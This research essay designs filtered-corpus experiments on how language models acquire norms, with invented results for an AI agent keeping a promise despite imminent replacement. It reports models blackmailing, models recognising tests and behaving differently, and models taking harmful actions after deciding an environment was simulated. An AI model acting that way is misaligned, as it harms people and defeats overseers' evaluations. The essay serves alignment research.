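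The team then changed only some of the answers. Dates came up in the answers to 734 of the 10,000 prompts. The student doubted the date when it trained on Gemini's answers to those prompts and Olmo's answers to the rest, but not when the team reversed the sources. However, when the team dropped the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the others, the doubt remained almost as strong. The same happened with blackmail and 540 prompts that involved role play.

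Replacing an answer has a larger effect than deleting it, because the replacement shows the model what to do in that case. After a deletion, the model's behaviour in that case depends on everything else it has learned, which here came from Gemini. Tice and colleagues likewise found that adding stories about well-behaved AI improved models' behaviour more than removing text about AI did.

### Seven explanations for a failed filter

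The DeepMind team began with seven hypotheses about why filters fail. Its experiments bear on them unevenly:

1. **Mild examples slip through.** The filter catches obvious cases, and the model generalizes from faint ones. The persistence of traits after dropping prompts fits this, but the team could not separate it from explanations based on a persona.
2. **Subliminal learning.** The team counts its results as evidence against this, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash started from different parameters. That argument is weaker than it looks, since Dong and colleagues and Tang and Yen found transfer between model families. A better objection is that the students didn't simply copy their teachers. They blackmailed more often than their teachers did and doubted the date less often.
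3. **A persona learned in pretraining.** Something in the fine-tuning data identifies the assistant as Gemini, and the model adopts everything it has read about Gemini. The three traits responded differently to the same changes, so a single "Gemini" character is unlikely to explain them all.
4. **A persona inferred from the fine-tuning data.** The model settles on the sort of assistant that would have written all the answers, and that assistant has the trait. When the team mixed the two sources at random, doubt about the date rose smoothly with Gemini's share. The team calls this mild support.
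5. **Prompts that leave the case open.** Nothing in the fine-tuning data covers the test situation, so the model falls back on its pretraining. This can't explain why date doubt and blackmail changed with the answers while the prompts stayed fixed, but it might explain distress.
6. **Prompts that mislead.** Some prompts, such as a large set of trick questions, could make a model generalize strangely even if every answer were perfect. The fixed prompts count against this too for date doubt and blackmail.
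7. **A trait fixed in pretraining.** No fine-tuning data would remove it. Olmo's answers largely did remove date doubt and blackmail. Pretraining may contribute to distress, because Gemini showed more of it than Olmo did after training on the same Olmo data.

### Four ways a trait can survive

Patil and colleagues' models still learned most of their grammar from filtered text. Because the models had no earlier training and the text was written by people, the grammar that survived filtering had to come from indirect evidence, examples the filter missed, or the network's own bias. In a fine-tuned assistant, a behaviour that survives filtering could also come from a prior learned in earlier training or from the teacher model that wrote the data. Each source calls for a different response. If the filter missed examples, a better filter helps. If the evidence is indirect, developers have to find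 it in examples that don't look relevant. A learned prior may require changes to midtraining or pretraining, and a trait inherited from a teacher may disappear only with a different teacher.

Existing experiments often leave two or more of these explanations open. Rosser and Lee's coding-only result looks like a learned prior, since code has little to do with presenting both sides of a question. But QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote the answers in Olmo's fine-tuning data, so the code could also have passed on a habit of those models. The "Okay" test favours the learned prior because it involved no fine-tuning. But the midtraining data included reasoning traces and instruction data, some of which may have come from other models with the same habits.

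Goodfire's 84% reduction has the same ambiguity. Removing the replies of four source models took out many that openly complied with harmful requests, but it also took out those models' other replies, which may have had an effect too. The same question applies to good conduct, because Kutasov and colleagues' advice dataset worked well only after Claude had rewritten the responses. The improvement may have come from better reasons in the responses, or partly from Claude having Anthropic's constitution in its context as it rewrote them.

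## Designing a filtered-corpus experiment for norms and goals

Researchers who edit an existing dataset often can't tell why a trait survived, because they know too little about what else is in the data. If they write the relevant part of the training text themselves, they can remove one case exactly and hold the rest constant. The following experiment on promises illustrates this, with results that are all invented.

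### Keeping a promise when it is costly

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model trained on stories about promises that are hard to keep will keep one in a kind of case the stories leave out. The team chooses four kinds of character (an employee, a supplier, an elected official and an AI agent) and four situations that make a promise hard to keep. The character has to turn down a better offer, do extra work, admit something embarrassing, or keep the promise despite being about to be replaced. For each of the 16 combinations, a language model writes 1,000 stories in which the character keeps the promise. In one, a supplier that has just lost its contract still trains the new supplier's staff, as promised.

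The missing case is an AI agent that has made a promise and is about to be replaced. To keep out other evidence about this case, the team starts from a model pretrained without documents about AI, like Tice and colleagues' filtered model, and trains copies of it on different sets of stories. If the team deleted the 1,000 stories about the missing case, a copy might break promises because it had never encountered an AI agent about to be replaced. So the team swaps each of these stories for one in which an AI agent is about to be replaced but has promised nothing.

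In the test, the model answers email for a clinic and has agreed to write notes on unfinished cases by the end of the day. It then receives a message that a new system will take over tomorrow. Its instructions base its rating on the number of emails it answers, so writing the notes will lower its rating. Adherence is the share of 200 such tasks in which the model writes the notes. Each task also has a version in which the notes don't affect the rating, to check that the model can write them.

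These are the invented results, averaged over five random seeds:

| Stories in training | Adherence in the missing case |
|---|---|
| No promises in any story | 40% |
| Promises in all 16 cases | 90% |
| 1,000 random promise stories swapped out | 89% |
| Missing case swapped out | 76% |
| Missing case and the other three AI-agent cases swapped out | 52% |
| Missing case and the other three replacement cases swapped out | 70% |
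| Missing case and 3,000 random stories from the other nine cases swapped out | 74% |

Swapping out the case lowers adherence by 14 points. The matched random control lowers it by only 1 point, so about 13 points of the drop come from losing that case in particular.

The model keeps 40% of its promises even without any promise stories. That figure includes what ordinary novels and news taught it about promises, and any disposition that the story-writing model passed on through unrelated text. The stories about all 16 cases add 50 points to it. The share of this gain that survives without direct evidence is

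(76 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 72%.

The averages don't show how much results vary between seeds. Suppose the five models trained without the missing case scored 84, 79, 76, 73 and 68%, and the five random controls scored 92, 90, 89, 88 and 86%. With one run of each, the team could have found a gap of anywhere from 2 to 24 points. With five runs of each, the average gap is 13 points, with a standard error of about 2.9 points. Tests of AI models often lack such estimates. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 papers on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

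The last three rows of the table depend on the team's guesses about which stories might help. Influence functions could find less obvious indirect evidence, such as a novel in the pretraining text about a dismissed butler who keeps his word to his successor.

### Four explanations and what they predict

The model might have learned an abstract rule, "keep your promises". Its conduct might instead spread from the training cases to similar ones. It might have taken on the character of someone in the stories who keeps promises. Or it might treat whatever its training doesn't cover as permitted. These accounts predict different results:

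| Account | Missing case swapped out | Other AI-agent cases swapped out too | Twice as many stories about the other 15 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract rule | Little change | Little further change | Same or higher |
| Spread by similarity | Moderate drop | Large further drop | Higher |
| Character drawn from the text | Little change | Large further drop if the AI agents were the main model for the assistant | Higher |
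| Permission by default | Drop to about 40% | No further change | Same or lower |

Adherence of 76% is evidence against permission by default. Doubling the number of other stories would test that account further, because an omission is more noticeable in a longer list. For example, Baines and colleagues' models used the omitted features of an invented programming language less as training went on.

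An abstract rule doesn't explain the invented results well either. Removing the other AI-agent cases lowers the score by a further 24 points, compared with 6 for removing the other replacement cases and 2 for removing random stories. Similarity and character both remain possible explanations.

To test whether similarity explains the results, the team must choose a measure of distance before seeing them. Otherwise it could always say that the stories that mattered most were the most similar. Activations are a better basis for this measure than written descriptions, as Liu and colleagues found for values. The similarities they calculated agreed closely across models and training methods, with an average correlation of 0.84, so the team could estimate the distances before training any copies. If the replacement stories were as close to the test as the AI-agent stories, the drops should be equal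 if similarity explains them, and drops of 24 and 6 would be evidence against that explanation.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides the best evidence that characters matter. It fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 stories about people. When told not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive characters started talking about crows. The paper repeated the training with the habits swapped, in case one was easier to learn. In ordinary conversations, the assistant showed the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10%. Instructing it to be dismissive reversed this preference, so the model had learned both habits and used the one that suited its current character.

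The same design would work for promises. In one set of stories, helpful characters keep their promises and dismissive ones break them, with as many promises kept as broken in every situation. In another set, the roles are reversed. If the assistant learns its behavior from characters who resemble it, it should keep promises after training on the first set and break them after training on the second. If it learns from similar situations instead, the two sets should produce the same behavior, because the balance of kept and broken promises in each situation is the same in both.

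The resemblance can be hard to notice. When the stories mentioned a helper's university, the assistant picked up the habit of helpers from elite universities 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for other helpers. The team should therefore assign names, education and tone at random across the 16 cases.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes an experiment in which the benefit of breaking a rule rises beyond anything in training. If keeping a promise in the stories takes at most a day's work, the team could test promises that take a month's. A model with a strict rule would keep these as often as the shorter ones, while a model that had learned to weigh the work involved would keep fewer.

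### An arbitrary norm system of the same size

Pretraining text is full of promises, so good results in the missing case might come more from that text than from a general ability to extend norms. A second arm of the experiment therefore uses rules that no society has. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) calls rules "silly" when following them has no direct effect on anyone's welfare, unlike important rules such as speed limits. Human societies have many silly rules, such as dress codes, so learning one is a realistic task.

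For a fair comparison, both systems need the same number of rules, and each rule needs the same logical form:

| Familiar system | Arbitrary system |
|---|---|
| Whoever makes a promise must keep it | Whoever accepts a blue card must ring a bell |
| Whoever borrows something must return it | Whoever opens a green box must turn it over |
| Whoever makes a mistake must tell the person it harms | Whoever crosses a bridge must tell the next person they meet |

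The team writes stories about both systems for the same 16 cases and removes the same one. Suppose adherence to the bell rule in the missing case is 2% without any relevant stories, 88% with all of them and 50% with the missing case swapped out. The surviving share is then

(50 − 2) / (88 − 2) = 56%,

compared with 72% for promises.

As with impossible languages, such a gap could mean that one system was harder to learn. Making the rules equally long may not prevent this, so the team should also compare how often the models follow each rule in the 15 cases that both sets of stories cover. If they follow the bell rule less often there too, they have learned it less well, and the result for the missing case shows little about how they extend it.

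Even in a fair comparison, the gap could come from familiarity or from purpose, because promises are familiar and also serve to let other people make plans. To test this, the team could give the bell a purpose too, such as telling the next shift that the room is empty. If the surviving share then rose from 56% to 72%, purpose would probably explain the gap, while no change would make familiarity more likely.

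*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) shows another problem with arbitrary norms. A small Gemma model answered exam questions alongside two other models, which shared their reasoning with it only if it followed an unstated rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". The researchers used 48 rules, chosen to be absent from pretraining text. Remembering earlier rounds was rarely enough for the Gemma model to learn the rule. Adding a component that inferred norms helped, but the better the Gemma model followed the rule, the more it also copied the other models' irrelevant habits.

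Those models learned from examples in their prompts, but training on stories could have the same effect. As a control, some characters could tap the table before ringing the bell, while others skip the tap and nobody objects. A model that always taps has copied a habit without learning which part of the behaviour the rule requires.

### Pairs that people agree on

Agent tasks are slow to write and hard for small models, so the team would also want minimal pairs. One early source is *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip in which Gallant behaves properly and Goofus doesn't. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) used 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, with the two names replaced by pronouns and each sentence labelled by who had acted. After training on half of them, the language model BERT classified 90.8% of the rest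 correctly, compared with 81.8% for twenty people who had no such training. The model may have learned the strip's own conventions as well as general norms.

The model did less well on other stories. Without further training, it correctly classified 74.1% of plot descriptions from a 1928 handbook for writers. The published precision and recall imply that about 74% of those descriptions had the same label, so always giving that label would have scored equally well. The model told the two kinds apart better than that strategy would, but the accuracy figure alone overstates its performance. The strip's sentences also lack context, and the two characters' actions can differ in many words.

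*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) introduces pairs that come closer to the linguists' standard. The two versions in each pair differ by one to three tokens, for example in whether someone comforts or mocks a crying child. Some pairs concern morality, some concern prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence, and others describe things without judging anyone's conduct. Five people rated 242 pairs without knowing the intended categories. The final set contains the 227 pairs for which at least four raters chose the intended better version, at least four identified the intended kind of standard, and the ratings of how moral the pair was fell within set limits.

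The team could select promise pairs by the same rule, but its results would then apply only to promises that nearly everyone thinks a person should keep. For disputed cases, it could compare the model's answers with the range of human answers instead of treating one answer as correct.

Pairs about other norms are an important control. In all 14 models that Liga and colleagues tested, the attention heads that changed moral judgments also changed judgments about prudence or manners. If removing promise stories also lowers scores on etiquette, the models may have become worse at judging conduct in general. Many of the internal features that seemed moral responded mainly to the word "morally" in the prompt, so the team should also test its pairs without such words.

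*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) finds that a model's verdict can also depend on the answer word, its position and its label. An experiment can control for this by testing every combination, so that keeping the promise is sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no", and is listed first as often as second.

### Finding a norm in ordinary text

Promises are harder to filter than prepositional phrases after a subject, which a parser can find, because a promise may be no more than "See you Friday" or a nod. The promise experiment mostly avoids this problem because the team knows which case each story belongs to. The team still has to filter the pretraining text, and it can measure how much that filter misses.

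Suppose the team hides 200 varied examples of the missing case in the pretraining text, and the filter finds 190 of them, or 95%. If the filter also finds 9,500 genuine examples, the number left is about

9,500 / 0.95 − 9,500 = 500.

The team can then add 500 more examples and retrain. If adherence hardly changes, the 500 the filter missed probably don't explain the result. This check works only if the hidden examples are as varied as the real ones, so people who don't know how the filter works should write them.

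Another weakness is that one model wrote all the stories. The copy trained without promise stories measures what that model passes on through unrelated text, but the model may also give its promise-keeping characters other virtues. Repeating the main comparison with stories by a model from another family would show whether the result depends on which model wrote them.

### Approval, stated choices and conduct

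A model can answer a question about promises correctly by predicting which answer people approve of. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates this prediction from other judgments by asking whether it is right to report someone, what people would do, and whether the model itself would report them. The team could ask the same three questions about each promise. If filtering the case out of the training data changes only the third answer, the model still has the norm but applies it less to itself.

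Even the third answer is only a statement, and the model may act differently. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) compares a typical test question with what an agent would encounter. In the question, the model is told that it will be retired tomorrow and could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it will. The agent's input contains lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and a cheerful email about a new model, with no mention of a choice. The paper also cites studies in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but carried them out as agents. The clinic task should therefore leave the model to work out from its emails that keeping the promise now means giving something up.

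*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses 248 scenarios to measure how often models act against their own judgment. In one, a hospital employee called Dana can report the true average waiting time of 38 minutes, or enter 29 and secure a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's own. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model consistently chose the honest figure when asked what Dana should do, but entered 29 in 20 of 32 attempts when told that it was Dana.

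In the scenarios that passed screening, the model took the action it had judged wrong about a fifth of the time, more often than in versions of the same scenarios without the pressure. Part of this gap between judgment and action may come from the format, because the model could reason before judging but had to act by giving a single letter. When it reasoned about the stakes before acting, its choices moved closer to its judgments. Choosing a letter is also much more like answering a questionnaire than acting as an agent.

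Later training also affected the gap. Meta's version of Llama 3.1 had it, but Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same pretrained model, had no detectable gap. The promise team should therefore give all its copies the same later training, and ideally repeat the experiment with a second training recipe.

Reblitz-Richardson also ordered each model to take the wrong action, to confirm that the test could detect wrong actions. In the clinic, the equivalent is telling the model not to write the notes. If a model writes them anyway, high adherence may only mean that it writes notes whenever someone mentions them.

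A model might also keep promises only when the people around it approve. To test this, the team could have the clinic's manager say that nobody will mind if the notes never arrive, while the colleague who was promised them still expects them. Asking the same question twice with the options reversed can't detect this problem. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) points out that a judgment is consistent if it stays the same when the options are reordered, but to be valid it must also withstand a user's slanted account of the facts.

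### Models that recognise tests

Models can often tell a test from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three commercial developers did best. These models were answering a direct question, so the figures don't show how often a model thinks about tests unprompted.

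Models that recognize a test rarely say so unprompted. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that the activations of six open models distinguished tests from real conversations, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign of this. The distinction was already present in Olmo models before any fine-tuning. The team running the filtered-corpus experiment therefore can't rule out test recognition by searching the transcripts for remarks about it, or by using models without chat training.

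Evidence on whether recognition changes conduct is mixed:

- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.
- In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), calling a harmful request hypothetical raised some models' compliance by up to 30 points, while calling it real or graded lowered compliance by 5 to 6 points.
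- Anthropic recreated, in simulation, a 2026 test in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Two newer models also took harmful actions, but only after stating that the environment was simulated.

Recognising a test can thus make a model behave worse as well as better. In the promise experiment, recognition matters most if it affects some copies more than others. If it raised every copy's adherence by 5 points, the differences between them would stay the same. But the copy trained on all 16 cases may recognise the situation more easily, because its training included 1,000 stories with nearly the same plot as the test. Recognition could also hide a real difference by pushing every copy close to 100%.

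*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) suggests a control that keeps the moral content fixed and varies how much the task looks like a test. The team could run the clinic task as a tidy puzzle, a realistic inbox and an inbox full of irrelevant messages, then ask each copy whether the task was a test. If the 13-point effect of removing the missing case appears in all three versions, test recognition is unlikely to explain it.

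### Small models or full pretraining

The seven versions in the first table, with five seeds each, require 35 models. Dai and colleagues' small models each took about 20.7 hours on one processor, so 35 would take about 725 hours and cost roughly $1,300 at the hourly price implied by Tice and colleagues' estimate. Pretraining 35 models of Tice and colleagues' size would cost about $1.2 million.

The small models could compare two endings of a story but couldn't manage a clinic's inbox. Even Tice and colleagues' much larger models were too weak for such tasks, so the clinic test would have to be very short or use an even larger model.

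Pretraining one model and training 35 copies of it on the stories is much cheaper. At the average length in *Story Imprinting*, 16,000 stories contain about 11 million tokens, so the 35 copies would train on about 385 million tokens in total. That is less than 0.1% of what Tice and colleagues used for a single model. The total cost would be little more than the $35,000 for the pretraining run.

The saving has two drawbacks. The copies share a starting point, so differences between seeds would understate how much separately pretrained models vary. The stories also come at the end of training, and Tice et al. and Minder et al. both found that timing can change the result. For about $140,000 more, the team could check both problems by pretraining four models from scratch, two without the missing case and two random controls, with the stories mixed in throughout training.
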